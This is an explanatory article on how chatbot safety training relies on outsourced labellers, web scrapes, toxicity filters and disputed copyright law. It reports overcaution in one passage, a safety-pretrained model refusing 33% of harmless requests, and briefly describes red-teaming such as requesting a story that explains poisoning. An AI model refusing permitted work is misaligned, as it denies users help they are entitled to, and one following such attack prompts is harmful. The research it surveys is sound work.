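# Labour and data sourcing in the safety training of chatbots

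## Where human labour and collected text enter a chatbot's training

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers written messages using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Without further work, the model will produce sexual, hateful and violent passages, sometimes unprompted. Developers use safety training to make such passages rarer. This training relies on text that developers copy from the web and collect from their own users, and on human judgement, most of it from people whom outside firms pay to read, sort, rank and write text.

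Those people are labellers, though companies and journalists also call them annotators, raters, contractors, crowd workers or data workers. A data vendor is a firm that recruits labellers or sells their finished labels to the developer. Sama, Scale AI and Surge AI are among the better known. Scale AI's clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn.

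Arguments about this arrangement concern three questions. The first is whether the training makes the chatbot produce less harmful text without making it refuse harmless requests. The second is who is harmed by the process, especially among the labellers who read the worst material. The third is who agreed to it, among the writers whose pages developers copied and the users whose conversations developers kept.

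### Why a model repeats what is on the web

The usual historical example is GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens.

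This procedure adjusts the model in the same way for an insult as for a recipe, so if the next word on the page was a slur, the model becomes more likely to predict that slur in similar contexts. A later OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), points out that predicting web pages well is a different task from helping a user safely.

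Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often models trained on web text produce toxic language. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five models write 25 continuations of each first half. A commercial tool called the Perspective API scored the results for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones.

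Much of this traces back to the training text. Gehman and colleagues ran the same scorer over the pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and found 4.3% of the documents toxic. OpenAI had collected those pages from links on the forum Reddit, and had already blocked its sexually explicit and otherwise offensive sections. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further, once on toxic documents and once on non-toxic ones. The chance that a harmless opening would produce at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77% after training on toxic documents, and fell to 23% after training on non-toxic ones. This is fairly direct evidence that training text causes toxic output, and the remaining 23% suggests that the tendency is hard to remove afterwards. However, such scorers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, and this one's results matched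 the researchers' own judgement 80% of the time on a sample of GPT-2's output.

Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean GPT-3's training data by hand, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a workshop discussion of other ways to reduce GPT-3's harmful biases. Developers could change the training data, fine-tune the model on better text, train it on human feedback, or build a second model to filter its output. The participants thought none of these was a complete solution, and developers have since come to use them together.

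### From web page to chatbot

The OpenAI models that led from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, are a good example because researchers and reporters have described each stage. The collected text might include an amateur pirate story in which the captain shouts "I will kill you" at the man who stole his parrot.

The pirate story enters the training data through a web scrape, which is text that a program has copied from websites. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, the best-known public collection. Brown and colleagues took 41 monthly batches of it from 2016 to 2019 and added Wikipedia, two collections of books and a further set of linked web pages. The people who wrote all these pages are the suppliers at this stage. The pirate story's author only put it online.

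OpenAI has since added more sources of training text. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least twenty times what it assembled for GPT-3. The text still includes Common Crawl, along with pages that OpenAI's own crawler fetches, material from partner organisations and text that earlier OpenAI models wrote. The company also uses conversations with ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. Such conversations are production data, meaning what real users type into a deployed system and what it answers.

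Developers then filter the collected text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept the Common Crawl pages that most resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. This filter selected for good prose, so a well-written threat could pass it. Developers now screen for harm as well. OpenAI lists keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, as methods it may use against illegal content. A crude rule against the word "kill" would remove the pirate story along with the real threats. A classifier might do better, but somebody has to label the examples it learns from.

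No labeller takes part in pretraining. The model processes the story as a string of tokens and becomes very slightly better at predicting what angry captains shout. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled tendency to answer or decline questions.

Labellers do most of their visible work in fine-tuning, a later round of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples and judgements. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Most of the requests, or prompts, came from people trying out earlier versions on a test page, where they repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on what they typed. Labellers wrote the rest. The researchers left out requests from customers who had built the model into their own products.

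Labellers wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts in the training set. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A labeller would also write the answer to a request for a pirate story, and could reasonably let the captain make a threat.

A labeller's discretion depends on the labelling guidelines, the written instructions for judging an item. Under the InstructGPT guidelines, labellers had to work out what the user wanted and watch for untrue, biased or toxic replies. Vendors seem to write some instructions too. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge AI, listing websites that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers.

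Labellers also make preference comparisons, judging which of several replies to a prompt is better. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine replies at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. If one reply keeps a fictional captain's threat inside the story and another breaks off to threaten the user, the labeller ranks the first higher. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a reply a high score if labellers would probably prefer it. InstructGPT then wrote replies to 31,000 user prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed InstructGPT towards replies with high scores. This last step used the reward model's scores in place of new judgements from the 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result mostly reflected the preferences of their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader idea of human values.

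While training InstructGPT, the researchers prioritised helpfulness when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Anthropic's account of the work in 2026 puts more emphasis on safety. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report released with the model, lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers. Adversarial testing, better known as red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and fix weaknesses. For example, a red-teamer might ask for a pirate story in which the captain accurately explains how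 to poison a crew. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also reports testing the model on difficult requests from production data and from human red-teaming.

It is harder to find out who the labellers are than it was in 2022. OpenAI's EU disclosure contains one line on the subject, "OpenAI and our vendors create data", with an example about professional office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions preference data but not who produced it. Anthropic disclosed slightly more about an earlier generation of models. In the Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources.

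The last safeguard, a harmful-content classifier, runs while people use the chatbot. It is a model that scores text for categories such as sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm, and it can check both what the user types and what the chatbot is about to send. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe one they built at OpenAI in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They sampled production data and masked personal details. Outside annotators then labelled the samples by category and severity, and OpenAI's own auditors checked some of the labels. Imprecise guidelines left annotators to their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels impaired the model's training.

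Markov and colleagues use the captain's outburst, "I will kill you", as one of their examples. It counts as violence under their taxonomy, though they acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction, and they provide a separate, permitted level for neutral depictions of violence in context. A labeller who sees only the sentence and another who sees the whole story could both follow the guidelines and still disagree.

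Perrigo reported that ChatGPT's detector drew on tens of thousands of passages that OpenAI sent to Sama in Kenya. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the tool and said their work had also helped remove toxic text from training data. Labels used at the end of the process therefore also help filter data at its beginning. Classifiers can also noticeably change the responses a user gets. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as the company's strongest model of the time when its safety classifiers stay inactive, but only about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 when they trigger.

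If a user asks Claude for a pirate story and either allows Anthropic to keep the exchange or presses a feedback button, the company may train a later model on the exchange, including the story.

### Labelling for AI and moderating social media

A content moderator decides whether posts on a platform such as Facebook or TikTok may stay up, and each decision immediately affects the post and the people who would have seen it. A labeller's decision becomes one example among thousands, and its effect appears later, in how a model behaves. Labellers may have to produce harmful exchanges as well as read them. AFP reported in Dawn that workers allege, in lawsuits against Scale AI, that they had to discuss with a chatbot topics such as how to poison a person. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics in advance and lets them stop a task at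 any time.

Chatbot safety training has drawn on both the methods and the workforce of social media moderation. Social media companies had built detectors that learned from labelled examples to identify hate speech, and OpenAI borrowed the idea. Sama supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023), and it also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all work on language data.

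The names given to workers also make it harder to separate content moderation from AI training. Hellerstein's article presents people who worked on ChatGPT as content moderators, alongside people who worked for TikTok and Meta. Mathenge's documentary *Data Workers Organizing* (2024) traces the African Content Moderators Union to the conditions of data workers at Sama. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Kenyan workers as the labour behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and reports on their efforts to organise through the Data Labelers Association.

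People who write about labellers often cite evidence about moderators, and some of it applies to labellers better than the rest. Sama's Facebook moderators, by Perrigo's account, watched images and videos of executions, rape and child abuse. The labellers who worked on ChatGPT's detector read text, some of it graphic descriptions of similar acts. A study of the moderators' health makes harm to the labellers plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate how common or severe that harm is, because the medium and the amount of exposure differ. Evidence about a vendor's management applies more readily when the same firm employed both groups, though pay and targets can still vary between contracts.

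## Filtering harmful text out of web scrapes

A web scrape is too large for people to read, so developers use programs to filter it. They usually apply simple rules first and then run slower, more careful checks on part of what is left. These programs discard some harmless text, including text by or about minorities. Researchers disagree about whether developers should delete toxic text at all.

### How developers clean a scrape

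The simplest way to filter a web scrape is by source. A developer can skip every page on a list of banned sites, or keep only pages that people have recommended, as OpenAI did when it collected links from Reddit for GPT-2. Another simple method is to search the text for words on a list of banned words, called a blocklist. Lists of sites and words are both popular, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

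Classifiers score a whole passage instead of looking for single words (a later section explains how developers build them). In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They ran two classifiers and kept the higher score, accepting more false alarms to miss less harmful text.

The developer then picks a threshold and can delete the documents that score above it or down-weight them. Down-weighting means using the documents less often in training or making them count for less.

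Tagging keeps harmful text but labels it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker into harmful passages, which trained the model to predict the marker near such text. When the model generates text, a search procedure can drop any draft that the marker would probably follow.

Researchers also had another model rewrite harmful pages. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on rewritten text made models much less toxic but slightly lowered the quality of their writing. Rewriting can also flatten sarcasm and strong emotion, such as a pirate captain's shouting.

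### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a scrape contains a million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest removes 9,000 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of what it removes is harmful, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate flags many of them.

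Let *p* be the harmful share of the scrape, *r* the share of harmful documents the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. The harmful share of the removed text is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, which raises both *r* and *f*. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

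| Threshold | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Total removed | Harmful share of removed text | Harmful documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 60% | 0.5% | 10,950 | 55% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Low (strict) | 98% | 15% | 158,300 | 6% | 200 |

Going from the middle row to the strict one removes another 800 harmful documents and costs 99,000 harmless ones.

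The result also depends heavily on how much of the original text was harmful. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a classifier from Maini's project over 500 billion tokens of training text and counted 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. If 5.5% of the million documents were harmful, about half of what the middle filter removed would be harmful. These percentages depend on the scorer as well as the text, so they are not a neutral measure of how harmful the web is.

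Developers can reduce false alarms by using two filters in sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biological information that might help someone make a weapon. Their blocklist flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, which came to 9.36% of the documents for the last stage of training. In one version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, so the two filters together removed only 4.96%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, because it processed only the flagged documents.

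The right filtering threshold depends on how much damage a missed document does. *DETER* (2026) tested filtering with medical text as the unwanted topic. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the filter would have missed 15% of the medical documents. A model can learn a good deal about a topic from a few leftover documents, so the researchers instead deleted the highest-scoring documents until they had removed 20% of all tokens.

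### What the C4 blocklist removed

The best-known audit of a blocklist, now several years old, concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was used to train Google's T5 and other models. C4's creators started with the April 2019 batch of Common Crawl. They kept only pages that a program recognised as English with at least 99% confidence, and dropped very short pages and lines without final punctuation. They also deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of "dirty" words. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

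Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist and compared the two. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were therefore much longer than average, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

The auditors sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The auditors read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

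They also estimated which dialect of English each page used:

| Dialect of the page | Share the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures are rough because the dialect labels came from a statistical model built on tweets and US census data, and nobody knew who had written the pages. The blocklist also explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in C4, where it made up 0.07% of documents. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been only about 0.1% without the blocklist. Even so, a filter that removes one dialect nearly seven times as often as another is not selecting for harm alone. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

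### Classifiers have side effects too

Classifiers were the natural replacement, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested one in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored C4 with the Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Gehman and colleagues had used, then trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and one on each of three filtered versions. The table gives each model's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

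| Documents removed if they scored above | Share of C4 kept | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering worked, but its drawbacks grew quickly as the filters became stricter. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off for calling a text toxic, yet the strictest filter deleted 78% of the corpus. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, whereas the filtered models did worse on those about women. Filtering also disproportionately worsened predictions of text about minority ethnic groups and of tweets in African American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing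 Minority Voices* (2021) likewise reports that detoxified models became worse at understanding and continuing African American English.

Human raters agreed that filtering had made the models less toxic, but they often disagreed with Perspective, the toxicity scorer, about which outputs were still toxic. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower Perspective scores might therefore have removed more text about gay people without making the model any less toxic.

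Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one. This reduced the toxic rate after harmless openings from 44% to 5%, lower than the strictest training filter achieved. Filtering the output takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, and the protection disappears if they run it without the classifier.

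The choice of filter still matters a great deal. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over English pages from an August 2024 crawl to see which named people they removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. All five filters aimed at harmful text removed women's mentions at least as often as men's, though the difference was tiny for Perspective. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation that filters most often removed among Western women. A developer may want those pages removed, but removing them also changes what the model learns about women.

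The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A popular profanity detector flagged only 36% of the sentences that another classifier flagged as hate speech. Filters for good writing, like the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, were poor substitutes. One deleted 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters flagged as toxic.

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. Developers have few filters to compare for many smaller languages. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, warns of a lack of tools to remove adult content and personal information. It calls this a considerable problem for some languages, including those written without clear gaps between words.

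### Whether to remove toxic text at all

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model should sometimes see more toxic text, whereas everything so far has assumed it should see less. They reason that developers adjust nearly every model after pretraining, and that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity may be easier to steer away from it.

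The argument relies on the common view that each concept in a language model corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means two concepts share a line. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a developer could suppress it with less damage to everything else.

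They then tested the idea on language models with about a billion parameters. Every model saw the same amount of C4, to which the researchers added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They tried several ways of detoxifying each model:

- prompting, which means instructing the model to be respectful;
- steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes;
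- fine-tuning on example answers;
- DPO, a method that trains a model directly on preference comparisons.

A mixture with 10% 4chan text worked best with steering. The table compares this mixture with clean data, using the prompts from Gehman and colleagues. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the figure in brackets is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

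| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 (2.60) | 46.1 (2.62) |
| Prompting | 31.0 (2.62) | 24.8 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 24.8 (2.63) | 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20.4 (2.72) | 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13.3 (2.88) | 7.1 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning | 28.0 (2.68) | 25.8 (2.71) |
| DPO | 29.7 (2.71) | 13.0 (2.73) |

The 4chan text made the untreated model considerably more toxic and every treated model less toxic. The DPO result is the strongest, because toxicity fell by more than half with almost no increase in loss. The case for steering is weaker. On these prompts, medium steering with 4chan text gave nearly the same toxicity and loss as strong steering with clean data, so a developer could have used either.

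The experiment also does not quite test a normal filter, because the researchers added a large block of text from one notorious forum to C4, which had already been through its blocklist. Deleting the scattered harmful pages from an ordinary scrape could have a different effect. The researchers call the 25% mixture exaggerated and do not recommend it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) points out that the Perspective API changes over time, so these scores cannot be compared with those of Welbl and colleagues from 2021.

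In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only safe text. The others also saw harmful pages that Maini's team had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals, starting at the beginning of training or after 20% or 60% of it. In tests straight after pretraining, using ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. The models that first saw the rewritten pages after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

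This result is evidence against simply deleting harmful text, but it does not show that raw abuse is useful. The safe-only model was also not trained on thousands of examples of how to refuse, which alone could explain the result. Sam and colleagues note that the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest, so timing seems to matter as well.

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and inserted short comments, in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, into all of them and an equal amount of harmless text. They compared this with ordinary training and with a filtered version in which the model did not learn to predict the harmful documents. All the models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, then received the same fine-tuning. Those that had learned from the comments resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than either alternative. When the researchers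 kept the comments but stopped the model from learning the harmful documents, in a smaller test, most of the improvement in following the assistant's written principles disappeared. This is better evidence that the harmful text contributed something, though only when it came with a comment.

Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% by combining filtering with rewriting, refusals and tags. This result is sometimes cited in favour of filtering, but it cannot be credited to deletion alone. The full method may also have made the model too cautious. When Minder and colleagues tested the finished model, it refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for their own models.

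O'Brien and colleagues provide the strongest case for deleting harmful text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on dangerous biology, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models still knew little of it. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the best methods applied after pretraining. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities, but they could still use dangerous information if someone pasted it into the prompt.

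The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues measured how rude a model's text was after treatment, Sam and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model knew certain facts. A model has to recognise an insult to avoid it, but it can refuse to help make a virus more infectious without knowing how. Control of the finished model also matters, because a company that runs its own chatbot can keep the steering switched on, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove it, and the untreated 4chan model was the more toxic one.

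*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar compromise of adding examples of good behaviour, putting discussions of bad behaviour in context, and filtering selectively. It agrees that some toxic text helps a model recognise what to avoid, but says that specific technical topics, and perhaps especially harmful examples, still need filtering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the question as unresolved, noting evidence that harmful training data sometimes improves safety and sometimes damages it.

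*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) appears to go further, finding that models can perform best with no filtering at all. That result concerns a model's general quality and does not show that a model trained on unfiltered text is safe. None of these safety experiments used a model near the size of a leading commercial chatbot, so the best filtering policy for models of that size is still unknown.

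### What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders cannot easily check which policy a company follows. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports, mostly on models released up to 2024. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. Google wrote in its report on the Gemma models that it used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", but gave little more detail. Some open projects disclosed more. The Dolma team, which built the training text for the OLMo models, published its filters and checked its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

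Newer documents, such as OpenAI's EU disclosure, are only a little more specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from November 2026, reports that its developers removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data. They left detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Its description of these filters includes no threshold, error rate or share of text removed, the numbers an outsider would need to repeat the C4 audit on a current model.

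## Copyright and opt-outs for scraped text

A filter can only discard pages that the developer has already copied. The author of a page, even an amateur posting a story online, normally owns its copyright from the moment of writing. Whether a developer needs the author's permission depends on the country and the kind of copy. Two American judges have accepted training language models as lawful, while a German court has found that OpenAI's models contain unlawful copies of song lyrics. The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still undecided in November 2026.

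### Which copies matter

A crawler copies a story when it downloads and stores the page. The developer copies it again while cleaning it, turning it into tokens and running it through training, and the model may memorise parts of it. The chatbot may later reproduce a recognisable part of it in an answer. Judges can assess these acts separately, so a company can win a claim about training and still lose one about how it obtained the text.

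Safety work creates more copies of scraped text. If a filter flags the captain's threat, the developer may send the story to a data vendor, whose labellers read it on their own screens, perhaps in another country. The developer may then keep the passage and its label in a classifier's training set for as long as it retrains or tests the classifier. Rewriting harmful pages, as Maini's team did, raises another problem because US law gives authors a separate right over adaptations of their work.

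Much of this text is unlikely to lead to a copyright lawsuit. Someone who posts a death threat on a forum will rarely sue because it was copied. Disputes are more likely over published novels, journalism and lyrics that contain violence or sex.

### The American fair-use test

In the United States, a developer that copied without permission can argue fair use. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh:

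- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original;
- the nature of the work, since creative writing gets more protection than factual writing;
- how much of the work the copier took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

No single factor settles a case. The table shows which side each factor favoured in three rulings on AI training. The *Bartz* column covers only the copies that Anthropic made for training.

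| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on their books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. He noted that the authors had not alleged that users received infringing copies from Claude, since Anthropic ran software that filtered the model's answers. An output filter can therefore help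 a company's copyright defence as well as its safety record.

Anthropic settled over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. The authors receive about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). By the time of the approval, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large.

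The settlement sets no precedent, and it does not help people who write on the web because it covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. American authors must register a work before they can sue over it, and must do so promptly to claim the fixed sums known as statutory damages, but few people register a story before posting it on a forum.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors objected to Meta training its Llama models on their books. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they produced no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chhabria also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that idea, known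 as market dilution, and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. Both companies won on training, but the judges disagreed about whether authors with better evidence could win on market dilution.

In *Kadrey*, which is still ongoing, the authors also accuse Meta of sharing pirated books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a system in which users upload pieces of files to one another. Meta argues that any such uploading was part of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal his ruling on training, MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports.

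The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rights holder, though the case concerned a search engine that did not generate text. Ross Intelligence, which wanted to compete with Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw, hired a firm called LegalEase to produce about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters took thousands of questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries that its editors write. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote, so Ross was also reusing the editors' judgement as training labels.

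In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters's headnotes was not fair. Ross had argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this did not persuade the court because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Outsourcing did not protect Ross either, since on appeal it did not dispute its responsibility for copying by LegalEase and a subcontractor. This is relevant to any developer that relies on a data vendor.

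Rights holders and supporters of broad fair use both treated the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as important. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying the rule that nobody can own an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where judges are hearing the main chatbot cases.

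The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have brought similar claims. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 in statutory damages for each eligible work, so if the publishers won completely, damages could in theory reach $8.1 billion or more. The total could be much lower, because newspapers often register many articles together and a court may count them as one work.

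The US government supports the defendants and told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports. Rijo writes that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

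### Europe's exception and its opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online content, rights holders can make this reservation with a machine-readable notice. Anyone relying on Article 4 may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

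An author who objects to scraping has to do so in a machine-readable format. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that compiles image collections for AI training, downloaded a picture from a photo agency's website that prohibited automated copying in plain English. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled in December 2025 that the prohibition did not count as machine-readable at the time of the download. The same wording might count today, since language models can read it.

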